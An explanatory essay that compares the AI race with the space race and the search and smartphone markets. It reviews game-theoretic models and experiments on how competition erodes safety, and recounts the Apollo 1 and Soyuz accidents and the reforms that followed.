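# Historical technology races as comparisons for AI: safety, regulation and market structure

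## Three technology races and their comparison with AI

People who argue about artificial intelligence (AI) often compare its development to three earlier technology races: the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union, the contest among web search engines that Google won, and the contest among smartphone makers that left two main operating systems, Apple's iOS and Google's Android. Each race had lasting effects on safety practice, law and industry structure.

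The United States government made the comparison with the space race part of its AI policy in July 2025. In the introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), three senior Trump administration officials wrote that the country was in a race for "global dominance" in AI, which the United States and its allies had to win "just like we won the space race". They wrote that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards and reap broad economic ...".

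Anyone who compares AI to the space race assumes that the rivals are known, that some result counts as winning, and that both sides could tell when one of them had reached it. They also assume that the winner gets something the runner-up does not, and that coming second is bad enough to make winning "imperative", as officials put it. These assumptions are fairly easy to check in hindsight for the Moon landing. For AI, observers disagreed as soon as the plan came out. The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it, while Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) described a competition "with no clear prize or finish line". Not everyone uses the comparison to argue for hurrying. Verity Harding, a former head of policy at Google DeepMind whose book the review essay *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) discusses,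 takes the space race as a lesson in how rivals can agree on limits.

### The parts of a race

A technology race is a contest in which rivals try to reach a technical result first and expect a reward for doing so. A contest can have some of these features without the others, so it helps to consider each one separately.

The space race was between two governments. Scott, in *Beyond the Space Race*, describes it as a two-player contest driven by national pride and security concerns. The AI race is also usually described as a contest between two countries, with China in place of the Soviet Union. In an interview for the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman names the United States and China as the two major players. But companies build most of the models. Of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022,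 industry released all but three, according to *Silicon Sovereigns*. "The AI race" can therefore mean a contest between two states or one among a handful of companies, several of them in the same country, and speakers can switch between these meanings without noticing. The contest between the two states may itself be several races, and a country could lead in one while trailing in another. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* lists at least five, including the races to innovate, to bring AI into the economy and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses.

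A finish line is a result that ends a race, agreed in advance and observable by all. The agreement can be tacit. The Soviet government never publicly accepted that it was racing to the Moon, but everyone understood what a crewed landing would mean. Scott points out that milestones such as reaching orbit or landing on the Moon gave the space race closure and public validation. AI has no such milestone so far. The usual candidate is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but researchers do not agree on its definition.

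The wording of the Action Plan does not settle the matter either. It opens with a quotation from President Trump that sets the aim to "achieve and maintain" technological dominance. A country can achieve dominance on a particular day, but maintaining it has no end point. In a collection of Atlantic Council reactions to the plan by Brookie, Herr and colleagues, the analyst Trey Herr asked, "what are we racing toward?" Senator Mark Kelly has since proposed an answer. *The AI Race America Needs to Win* (Kelly, 2026) argues that the finish line must be economic opportunity for all Americans. That may be a good policy goal, but it is not a finish line in the sense of the Moon landing, because two honest observers could disagree about whether the country had reached it.

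The prize in a race is what the winner gets that later arrivals do not. Most of the benefits of building powerful AI would also go to a country that built it a year later, so they are not part of the prize. Being the first to land people on the Moon is exclusive by nature. Setting standards that other countries have to follow might also be exclusive, if the first mover can make its standards last. A scientific discovery that a rival can copy within months is hardly a prize, and Furman expects the United States and China to keep learning from each other and copying what they learn.

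The runner-up in a technology race may simply miss the prize, or it may end up worse off than before the race began. Politicians who speak of an AI race usually fear the second outcome. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) quotes Senator Chuck Schumer's warning that if America falls behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere", and Vice President Vance's fear of ending up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Arbel and Tokson, who are law professors, think such fears are much exaggerated. Furman takes an intermediate view. He told the Harvard Gazette that the second-best model may not be good enough for cybersecurity and military espionage, but that most of the economy can increasingly get by with a model well short of the best. If he is right, coming second would do serious harm to an intelligence agency but little to an accountant.

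### Network effects, defaults and platforms

Companies can compete fiercely for a prize even when no set milestone decides who wins it, as they did in search and smartphones. Explaining how this works requires a few terms from economics.

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. Furman's example is Facebook, which people needed to join if their friends were on it. A new network with a better design but no members had little to offer. He contrasts this with AI chatbots, where one person can use ChatGPT and another Claude without either losing anything.

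In the Atlantic Council collection by Brookie and colleagues, Esteban Ponce de León describes a related loop, in which better AI models may attract more users, whose activity supplies training data for still better models. These users need no contact with each other. A search engine, for example, may improve because millions of people have already clicked on useful results and ignored useless ones. A market without Facebook's kind of network effect could still concentrate through this loop, so Furman's chatbot example does not by itself show that AI will stay competitive.

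A default is the option a device or browser uses unless the user changes it. When someone types a restaurant's name into the search bar of a new phone, the query goes to the default search engine. The owner could switch to another engine in the settings in under a minute, but many people never open that menu, so being the default is worth a great deal of money.

A platform is a product, such as a phone operating system, on which other firms build and sell their own products. A bank writes its app for the phones its customers carry, and customers buy phones that run their bank's app. A new operating system with few apps therefore attracts few buyers, which gives firms little reason to write apps for it.

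Any of these can help to produce a winner-take-most market, in which one or two firms end up with most of the customers and profit. The Action Plan draws on this logic more than its talk of the space race would suggest. In the plan, the prize goes to the owner of the largest "ecosystem", and the plan aims to have America's allies build on American technology. This is a platform owner's strategy, and it creates a difficulty that the Moon programme did not have, because a platform needs willing customers. Vivek Chilukuri, commenting in CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan from a Washington think tank, saw a tension between calling publicly for dominance and asking allies to depend on the country that hopes to dominate.

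### The three races in brief

The space race is usually dated from 4 October 1957, when the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States launched its first satellite in January 1958 and opened NASA, its civilian space agency, later that year. In April 1961 the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, and six weeks later President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to a crewed Moon landing before the end of the decade. Newsweek's *NASA Chief Warns China Is Closing Gap in ‘New Space Race’* quotes NASA's current administrator, Jared Isaacman, on the agency's nine-month progress from Apollo 7, the programme's first crewed flight, to the Apollo 11 landing in July 1969. Five more landings followed, the last in December 1972. *Moonshot*, an essay on the current lunar programmes, attributes the cancellation of the remaining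 missions to politics and budget cuts.

The United States won the race to the Moon, but rivalry in space went on. Isaacman, the head of NASA, now speaks of a "new space race" with China, which plans to land astronauts there before 2030. The Axios verdict that victories in such races "haven't lasted long or meant much" seems half right here. More than half a century later, the United States is still the only country to have put a person on the Moon, but its lead has shrunk enough to worry Isaacman.

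The web search race began without a single triggering event like the launch of Sputnik. Many services appeared in 1994 and 1995, including Yahoo, which began as a directory that its founders compiled by hand, and Lycos, Excite and AltaVista, whose software crawled the web and indexed the words on its pages. Google followed in 1998, growing out of a Stanford research project that ranked a page partly by the links other pages made to it. By the mid-2000s Google led the American market, and Microsoft, which relaunched its own search engine as Bing in 2009, never came close to catching up. In August 2024 a federal judge in Washington ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in general search. Google's status as the default search engine played a large part in the ruling.

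Smartphones, too, existed before the iPhone, which people now remember as the start. Nokia and BlackBerry were already selling them by the million when Apple released the iPhone in June 2007. Apple opened its App Store to outside developers in July 2008, and the first phone with Google's Android system went on sale that October. Google let manufacturers use Android without a licence fee, and Samsung and many others adopted it. Nokia dropped its own system in favour of Microsoft's in 2011 and sold its phone business to Microsoft in 2014. By the end of the decade, Microsoft and BlackBerry had both given up their own phone systems. Nearly every smartphone now runs iOS or Android; the main exception is Huawei's HarmonyOS, in China.

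### Two states with a goal, many firms with customers

In the space race, two states pursued a goal that one of them had publicly announced, with a deadline. Once American astronauts had walked on the Moon, the race was over, and much of the political reason for spending the money was gone. No single event could have ended the search or smartphone contest in the same way. A search company with the most users had to keep spending for as long as it wanted to keep them.

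Being first also meant something different in the Moon race than in search and smartphones. The United States won the Moon race by getting there before anyone else. Google was not the first search engine, and the iPhone was not the first smartphone. The advantage in those markets came from being ahead while users, advertisers and developers were forming habits that they would later find hard to change. Search and smartphones therefore do not show that the first company to build a technology keeps the market.

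| | Space race | Search engines | Smartphones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | The United States and the Soviet Union | Yahoo, AltaVista, Google, Microsoft and others | Apple, Google with its partner manufacturers, Nokia, BlackBerry, Microsoft |
| Goal | A crewed Moon landing and safe return before 1970 (the American goal) | The most searches, with no end point | The most phone owners and app developers, with no end point |
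| Prize | National prestige and a display of technical power | Advertising revenue | Profit on handsets, a share of app sales, advertising revenue |
| Who paid | Taxpayers | Investors, then advertisers | Investors, then phone buyers and advertisers |
| Who bore the risk | Flight crews with their lives, taxpayers with their money | Investors with their money, users with their privacy | Investors and app developers with their money, users with their privacy and security |

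The last row matters for any argument about safety. The physical danger of a Moon flight fell mostly on a small number of trained volunteers who understood much of the risk. Billions of people faced a milder risk when they typed their worries into a search engine or carried a phone that recorded their location, and few of them had thought about it beforehand.

AI fits more than one column of this table. Officials describe it in the terms of the first column, while much of the money comes from the people in the other two. Furman observed in the Harvard Gazette that the AI companies' valuations and capital spending are what one would expect of firms trying to dominate a winner-take-most market, as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. He thinks it "far from certain" that AI will turn out to be such a market. Investors are paying for the chance to dominate AI as Google did search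 before anyone knows whether that is possible, and governments are encouraging them in order to win a race, though nobody has defined what winning would mean.

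## Why competition can reduce safety

Safety tests take time, and a developer that runs them may lose to a rival that skips them. If the consequences of losing are bad enough, every rival has a reason to cut some tests, even when all of them would prefer a slower and safer race. The usual examples from the space race are the fatal Soyuz 1 flight and Apollo 1 test, both in 1967. Researchers have mostly used game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to work out when this pressure is strong or weak.

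### A five-round race in numbers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paid volunteers to play a simple game of this kind. Two players each run a company and, in every round, choose simultaneously between safe development, which moves the company 1 step forward, and unsafe development, which moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe development also earns more immediately. Two safe players earn 1 unit each in a round, and two unsafe players earn 2 each. If their choices differ, the unsafe player earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The player with more steps at the end wins 100 units, and players who tie get 50 each.

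After the last round, the winner, or each player in a tie, may suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The probability of this setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

Suppose that the maximum risk is 60% and the game lasts five rounds. If companies A and B both play safe throughout, they tie and finish with 55 units each. If B instead plays unsafe in the first round only, it finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize, but with a 12% risk of losing it. A can restore the tie by also playing one unsafe round.

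| Unsafe choices | Steps (A, B) | Risk of a setback (A, B) | Average earnings (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 5 | 0%, 0% | 55, 55 |
| B in round 1 | 5, 5.5 | 0%, 12% | 4.6, 93.6 |
| B in round 1, A in round 2 | 5.5, 5.5 | 12%, 12% | 49.3, 49.3 |
| Both in every round | 7.5, 7.5 | 60%, 60% | 24, 24 |

A's answer makes sense, since 49.3 units is far better than 4.6. But both companies are now worse off than if both had played safe, and B can regain the lead with another unsafe round. If this continues until both play unsafe all the time, they are still level, and each can expect less than half of what two safe players would get. Neither can return to safe play alone, because a single safe round would give the other the prize.

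### Rivals, hostility and information

The game has two players of equal ability. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had earlier modelled a race between any number of teams, n, of different abilities, and much of the later work on AI races starts from this model. The paper was first published as an Oxford technical report and then, in 2016, as a journal article. In the model, each team wants to build the first powerful AI. Chance gives each team a capability between 0 and some maximum, µ. The team then chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.

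The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference because those teams never finish. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

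Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. In one case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its probability of winning by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth the safety level times e. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in n in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when safety equals µ/(en), capped at 1. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% risk of disaster, and five teams choose 0.2, which gives an 80% risk. If the two teams halve their enmity, e, they take full precautions and the risk disappears.

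A high µ lowers the risk in every version of the model, because skill then decides the race and cutting corners gains a team little. Knowledge has a less obvious effect. The formulas give these risks of disaster for µ = 2 and full enmity:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No capabilities | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

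A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it cuts its safety precautions until the runner-up no longer finds it worthwhile to compete. A narrow lead therefore leaves little room for precautions.

There are exceptions. If both µ and enmity are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. Adding teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. At µ = 5 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to about 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others. Still, the main result is a problem for anyone who recommends openness between rivals as a safety measure. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy also makes it harder to build the trust that would reduce enmity.

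These percentages are not forecasts, because each team in the model sets its precautions once and then competes in a single race. A real government or large company can change course partway through, merge with a rival, or come under pressure from courts and voters, and the model can't be used to estimate how much any of this would improve safety.

### Short races and long races

Armstrong's model rewards developers only at the finish, but a company can also earn money along the way. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes both kinds of reward in its model, on which the five-round game is based. A race has W steps. Safe developers pay a cost c in each round and move at speed 1. Unsafe developers avoid this cost and move at a speed s greater than 1, so they need only W/s rounds. The faster developer earns a benefit b in each round, and the first to finish wins a much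 larger prize, B. An unsafe developer may suffer a setback that wipes out its earnings, with probability p if it is always unsafe and a proportionately lower probability if it is unsafe only some of the time. It may also be caught, and then it earns nothing in that round.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever earns more instead of working out the best strategy. Some always play safe, some always play unsafe, and others start safe and then repeat their rival's last move.

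In a short race, the prize matters far more than the income along the way. A prize of 10,000 that takes 100 steps to reach is worth 100 per step, compared with a benefit of 4 per round. Two unsafe developers reach their shared prize s times as fast as two safe ones, but lose it with probability p. As a pair, they therefore do better by being unsafe if p is below 1 − 1/s, which is 33% when s is 1.5.

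Individual developers have less reason to be safe than developers do as a group. A safe developer gets half the prize against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, so it gets three times as much over the two encounters, and gets it s times as fast. Safe behaviour therefore spreads only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78% in the example. Between 33% and 78%, developers drift towards being unsafe even though they would be better off if everyone were safe. Han and colleagues want regulation in this range. Above it, self-interest is enough to make developers safe, and below it, they argue, enforced safety would reduce welfare. They measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, so a regulator who also counted harm to bystanders would want to step in at a lower risk.

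In a long race, developers care more about the income they might lose than about the prize. If the same prize lies a million steps away, it is worth only 0.01 per step. Safe and conditional strategies then prevail even at a setback risk of 60%, at which unsafe developers dominate the short race. When the setback risk is low, developers can be more cautious than is good for them as a group, and Han and colleagues recommend encouraging risk-taking. A safety rule that helps in a short race could therefore do harm in a long one. To decide whether to impose one, a regulator needs to estimate how far away the finish is, which is impossible in a race without an endpoint.

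A population of 100 imitators may be a fair model of start-ups in a crowded market, but it is a poor model of two governments, or of the few companies that build the most capable AI models, because each of these can study its rivals individually and bargain with them.

### Leaders and laggards

Governments can also wait to use a technology until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, models this choice. Two states advance at random through three levels of knowledge, and in each period they decide whether to wait or to deploy the technology. At the top level, the technology is perfectly safe. Below that, a state can deploy either the strongest version it can build, with a high risk of a disaster that harms both states, or a weaker version it understands better. Losing the race is worse when the two states are more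 hostile to each other, but never as bad as a disaster.

A state that is behind usually waits if enmity is moderate or if its technology is too weak to win with. If it is desperate to avoid losing and has a fair chance of success, it deploys its most capable version despite the danger. Stafford and colleagues compare such a state to a runner who is just far enough behind that cheating is the only way to win. The leader may then take more risk too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. If the laggard catches up, the danger falls, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

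A close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. But in Armstrong's model with public capabilities, the leader takes the fewest precautions when the runner-up is close. The models differ mainly in whether competitors can wait. If two states are level in AI, the safety of the race depends on whether either would hold back a system it did not yet understand.

Stafford and colleagues also find that safety research can increase the overall risk of disaster. In one of their examples, enmity is low and the strongest available version of the technology has a risk of disaster of more than about 20% each time a state deploys it. The rivals may then both deploy nothing while one of them is ahead. If researchers reduce the risk per deployment to just below 17%, both states always deploy their strongest version, and the overall risk rises. Further safety improvements lower the overall risk again.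 At high enmity, states are more likely to deploy the dangerous version anyway, so making it safer is more likely to help.

The paper treats each state as a single decision-maker that can see exactly how much its rival knows. It leaves out companies inside the state that want to sell the technology, and it reports only the least dangerous equilibrium when there are several. It cannot show that real governments would reach that equilibrium.

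### When pausing is in a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether a state would ever stop racing on its own depends on how bad a disaster would be. At full enmity in Armstrong's model, a disaster is no worse than a defeat, but Roussel and colleagues let it be many times worse. In their model, two states choose whether to pause or to race towards superintelligence, an AI far better than people at nearly all economically relevant thinking. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% risk of a catastrophe that hits both. They measure the harm from this catastrophe, C, in multiples of the benefit of a safe win.

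If two equally capable states compete for a prize that goes entirely to the winner, and technological uncertainty is at the lower of the two levels the paper illustrates, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time. According to the paper's formulas, a state should pause alongside a pausing rival if C is above about 1.6, but should pause while its rival races only if C is above about 8.9. Both states therefore race when C is below 1.6 and pause when it is above 8.9, whatever they expect of each other. Between these thresholds, each wants to do what the other does, so the outcome depends on trust. Doubling the technological uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is then less likely to win. If one state is well ahead, the leader may pause while the laggard races.

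In Roussel and colleagues' model, two states that pause still compete, and each has an even chance of reaching superintelligence safely. Pausing in this sense is closer to slow, careful development than to a moratorium under which nobody builds superintelligence. The model also leaves out how each state would check that the other had paused.

The paper argues that governments now see losing control of AI as more damaging than they once did, citing expert statements, opinion polls and the new AI safety institutes. None of this evidence measures how much of a lead a government would give up. The paper also acknowledges that its model ignores that a president facing an election may value a short-term lead more than the country as a whole should. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called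 for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be built safely.

### How people played the game

Fernández Domingos and Han analysed the choices of 338 of the people they recruited online to play the game described above. Each game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The two main predictions, registered before data collection, were that people would play safe more often when the maximum setback risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would predict unsafe play.

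Both predictions failed. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 55.8% of the time when the maximum risk was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Their choice of gamble did not predict how they played.

The researchers added the group with a maximum risk of 10% after seeing how the first participants had behaved. Its members chose unsafe 64.0% of the time. In a simple comparison, this was significantly more than in the other groups, but not after the researchers controlled for the players' backgrounds and risk preferences. The groups also played on different dates, and 69% of this group came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with a maximum risk of 60%. Unsafe play was not a mistake at such a low risk, because two players who were always unsafe could expect 61.2 units each over a game of average length, compared with 59 each for two who were always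 safe.

In exploratory analyses, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people were more likely to play unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who had just played safe and was about level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high after an unsafe move by the rival. The researchers had not registered this as a prediction, so it may be due to chance. In the type of analysis they had registered, the effect was only borderline (p = 0.057).

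The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to unsafe. This difference just reached statistical significance when the analysis controlled for a player's first move (p = 0.048), but not otherwise (p = 0.11). Among people who had just played unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated difference was in the opposite direction. Each choice also depends on everything that happened earlier in the game, so the researchers warn against interpreting any of these links as causal.

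All participants had a rival, so the experiment cannot show how much of their unsafe play was due to competition. The prize of 100 units was worth £2. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and only the winner could have one, so a player could avoid all risk by staying behind. A company that comes second with an unsafe product can still have an accident. Its decisions also pass through managers, engineers and lawyers, and the experiment offers no evidence on how they would act.

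### Rushed work in structural biology

The first team of scientists to publish a discovery gets most of the credit, which helps it win grants and promotions. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) examines whether this competition makes scientists careless. It studies structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive scores each structure on objective measures of quality, such as resolution. It also records when teams collected their data, which lets Hill and Stein see which scientists were working on the same protein at the same time, according to What's New Under the Sun, a newsletter on innovation research.

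The researchers predicted how often each protein's structure would be cited, using facts known beforehand, such as how many papers had already been written about the protein. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Scientists were 4 percentage points, or 60%, more likely to be racing each other to solve structures at the 90th percentile. They finished these structures more than two months faster, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

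Difficulty does not seem to fully explain why quality is lower for promising proteins. When Hill and Stein controlled for complexity, their estimates hardly changed. They also looked at structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to solve a wide variety of structures and who care less about publishing first. Quality fell less steeply with a protein's promise in these groups than in others, whereas difficulty alone should have lowered it just as steeply. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists believed they faced. Those who expected more competition said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

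The penalty for coming second in this field is moderate. In a companion paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025), Hill and Stein found that teams beaten to publication received 21% fewer citations. Apparently, people hurry even when a race is not winner-take-all.

Other teams later made up most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment at about $120,000 per structure. Hill and Stein estimate that this has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Their study is the best evidence here that racing lowers the quality of real work, but it measures the quality of protein structures, not accidents, and another team can replace a poor structure. A large AI company could also lose customers or be sued if its product does harm, and a government could lose votes. These pressures might make them more careful than a laboratory, or the larger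 prize might make them less careful. Protein data cannot show which is true.

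## Accidents and safety practice in the space race

Both sides in the space race had fatal accidents in early 1967. On 27 January, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee died in a fire during a launch-pad test of the first Apollo spacecraft meant to carry a crew. On 24 April, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when his Soyuz 1 spacecraft hit the ground at high speed. Judging whether the race caused these deaths requires knowing what went wrong in each case. The American accident is much better documented because NASA published its investigation.

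### The Apollo 1 fire

The crew were rehearsing a launch on top of an unfuelled rocket. Technicians had sealed them in and filled the cabin with pure oxygen at 16.7 pounds per square inch, slightly above the outside air pressure. Air is about one-fifth oxygen, so the cabin held more than five times as much oxygen as the same volume of air. Many materials that barely smoulder in air burn fiercely in such an atmosphere. In orbit the astronauts would also have breathed pure oxygen, but at about 5 pounds per square inch.

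The fire began while a communications fault was holding the simulated countdown at ten minutes to launch. The Apollo 204 Review Board, named after the mission's official number, reconstructed what followed almost second by second.

| Time from the crew's first report of fire | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds before | A brief interruption in the electrical power, probably when the fire started |
| 7 seconds after | Flames spread along the left wall |
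| 15 seconds | The cabin bursts under the pressure of the hot gas |
| 25 seconds | The air inside is lethal |
| About 5 minutes | Rescuers have all three hatches open |
| Almost 9 minutes | Firefighters arrive |

The Board never established for certain what started the fire, but it considered an electric arc most likely, somewhere near the equipment that supplied the crew with oxygen. The wires there had Teflon insulation, which resists fire but wears through easily when it rubs against metal. In earlier tests, overheated bundles of these wires had not started a lasting fire in pure oxygen, but those tests used the low cabin pressure of orbit. The fire spread along strips of Velcro and nylon nets that kept dropped objects out of the equipment, and the nets scattered drops of burning nylon around the cabin.

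The innermost hatch opened inwards, so higher pressure inside the cabin held it shut. White, in the centre seat, seems to have reached for the handle while still strapped in, as the emergency procedure required. Flames kept Grissom from reaching a valve that would have vented the cabin, but the Board estimated that opening it would have delayed the rupture by less than a second. The crew lost consciousness moments after the cabin burst and the pressure fell.

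### Why nobody expected a fire

NASA routinely classed a test as hazardous if it involved fuel, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, explosive devices or an altitude chamber, so a rehearsal on an unfuelled rocket did not qualify. The crew had asked the planners to add an escape drill to this test because the next test would use a fuelled rocket and counted as hazardous.

Experience was also reassuring. Technicians had filled the same spacecraft with pure oxygen at above normal air pressure four times before, for a total of six and a quarter hours, and nothing had burned. NASA's earlier Mercury and Gemini spacecraft had also used pure oxygen without a fire.

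The Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* called the test conditions "extremely hazardous" and said that everyone responsible had failed to recognise the danger. No fire or medical team was standing by, and there was no procedure for a fire inside the cabin. The rescuers' masks were designed for toxic fumes and were inadequate in thick smoke. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch sites, the Kennedy Space Center's safety office considered the failure to recognise the danger the report's key finding, because classing the test as hazardous would have put the missing precautions in place.

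The air inside the spacecraft became lethal within half a minute, so firefighters at the pad had little chance of saving the crew. A hazard review might have prevented the deaths if it had led someone to question combining nylon with high-pressure oxygen.

### Warnings about the contractor

More than a year before the fire, NASA sent a team to find out why North American Aviation, which was building the spacecraft, was late and over budget. Samuel Phillips, the Air Force general who directed the Apollo programme, wrote in the *Phillips Report* (1965) that he could find no "substantive basis for confidence" in the company's future performance. The first crewed spacecraft was more than a year behind schedule. The company's inspectors let through many defects that NASA's inspectors then caught, and its factory shipped hardware with thousands of hours of work still to do.

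Some of this was still true of the spacecraft that burned. When it reached Florida in August 1966, the company had not carried out 113 significant engineering orders, and engineers issued another 623 afterwards. Investigators found poorly installed wiring and a wrench socket left inside. *Searching for Order*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Apollo spacecraft, describes another warning. Owen Morris, the official in charge of reliability, listed 71 possible points of failure that the company had apparently done nothing to eliminate.

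Phillips was trying to get the programme back on schedule, and he thought the company could do the work better with fewer people. His review did not predict the fire, and the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, which displays a Senate memo about the review, notes that it had little direct bearing on the disaster. The review mattered politically because NASA's administrator, James Webb, apparently did not know it existed, and because NASA had failed in its legal duty to keep Congress fully informed.

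### Twenty months of changes

Apollo 7 launched with the next Apollo crew on 11 October 1968, more than 20 months after the fire. By then, NASA and North American had changed the spacecraft considerably.

| Spacecraft in January 1967 | Spacecraft in October 1968 |
|---|---|
| Pure oxygen in the cabin on the launch pad | 60% oxygen and 40% nitrogen on the pad, pure oxygen at low pressure in orbit |
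| Inner hatch that opened inwards, beneath two others | One main hatch that opened outwards within seconds |
| Nylon and other flammable materials throughout the cabin | Glass-fibre cloth and strict limits on anything flammable |
| Wiring exposed to damage | Wiring with protective covers |
| Fire tests mainly on small samples | Fire tests in a full-size model of the cabin |

The Board had asked for less flammable material and a faster way out. It had also asked for full-size fire tests, because its own reconstruction had shown that small samples could be misleading. It wanted NASA to study a cabin with two gases further, but did not tell the agency to give up pure oxygen. A two-gas cabin needs equipment to keep the gases in balance, and a crew may not notice that it is getting too little oxygen, so the Board did not want NASA to remove one danger by creating another. NASA compromised by putting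 nitrogen in the cabin only on the pad, where the pressure was high.

NASA was already developing a second version of the spacecraft before the fire, so not every improvement resulted from the fire. But the delay after the fire gave engineers time to rework that version, which Apollo 7 used. George Low, who took over the spacecraft programme in April 1967, set up a board that had to approve every design change. NASA also flew three uncrewed missions between November 1967 and April 1968 to test the Saturn V rocket, the lunar lander and the command module's heat shield.

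Congress also wanted a permanent check on NASA, so it created the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel in the law authorising the agency's 1968 budget. As *NASA Safety Panel Warns of “High Risk” for Artemis III* explains, the panel reports to both Congress and NASA's administrator. A NASA manager therefore cannot easily withhold its warnings from either, as happened with Phillips's review. But NASA can launch against the panel's advice. In 2003, all the panel's members resigned after the Columbia accident investigators and critics in Congress questioned its effectiveness.

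### Soyuz 1 and Soyuz 11

The Soviet Union had not flown a cosmonaut for two years when it launched Komarov on 23 April 1967. In that time, the United States had flown ten crews in its Gemini spacecraft. Komarov was to dock his Soyuz with a second one, and two of the second crew would spacewalk across to his.

Soyuz was not ready. The first of its three uncrewed test missions went out of control in orbit, the second ended in an explosion on the launch pad, and the third came down with a hole burned through its heat shield. On Komarov's flight, one of the two solar panels failed to open, which left the spacecraft short of power and hard to steer. Controllers cancelled the second launch and ordered him to return. The main parachute then stuck in its container, and the reserve parachute tangled with a smaller one that was already out.

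Soviet investigators concluded that pressure on the walls of the container had trapped the parachute. Boris Chertok, a senior engineer in the programme, later blamed instead a factory mistake that had left the inside of the container rough and sticky. The second spacecraft probably had the same defect, so cancelling its launch may have saved three more lives.

Diaries and memoirs describe pressure from Soviet leaders for a success in 1967, the revolution's fiftieth anniversary, and are good evidence that managers knew Soyuz had serious problems. More dramatic stories, in which Komarov knew he would die or cursed his superiors during the descent, rest on disputed testimony.

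Engineers enlarged the parachute container, polished its inside and flew several more uncrewed missions. The next cosmonaut flew on 26 October 1968, 18 months after Komarov's death and two weeks after the launch of Apollo 7.

The second fatal Soyuz flight came after the race to the Moon was over. In June 1971, three cosmonauts spent about three weeks on Salyut 1, the first space station. As they returned on Soyuz 11, a valve meant to open near the ground and let in fresh air opened in space, when explosive bolts separated the sections of the spacecraft. The cabin lost its air, and the crew died within minutes. They had no pressure suits, and the cabin was too small for three people wearing them. The Soviet programme redesigned the valve and cut the crew to two, both in suits. It did not fly a crew again until September 1973.

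### Learning in public and in secret

NASA's investigation was not fully independent, since most members of the Board worked for the agency. *Chariots for Apollo*, the history to which *Searching for Order* belongs, reports that many journalists therefore doubted the full story would ever come out. The Board published its list of defects even though it was "very concerned" that readers would take it as an indictment of the whole space programme. The U.S. Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences questioned the investigators, as well as Webb and the president of North American, J. L. Atwood, and published the testimony. The committee's report, *Apollo 204 Review Board Summary* (1968), repeats the finding that neither NASA nor the contractor had recognised the danger.

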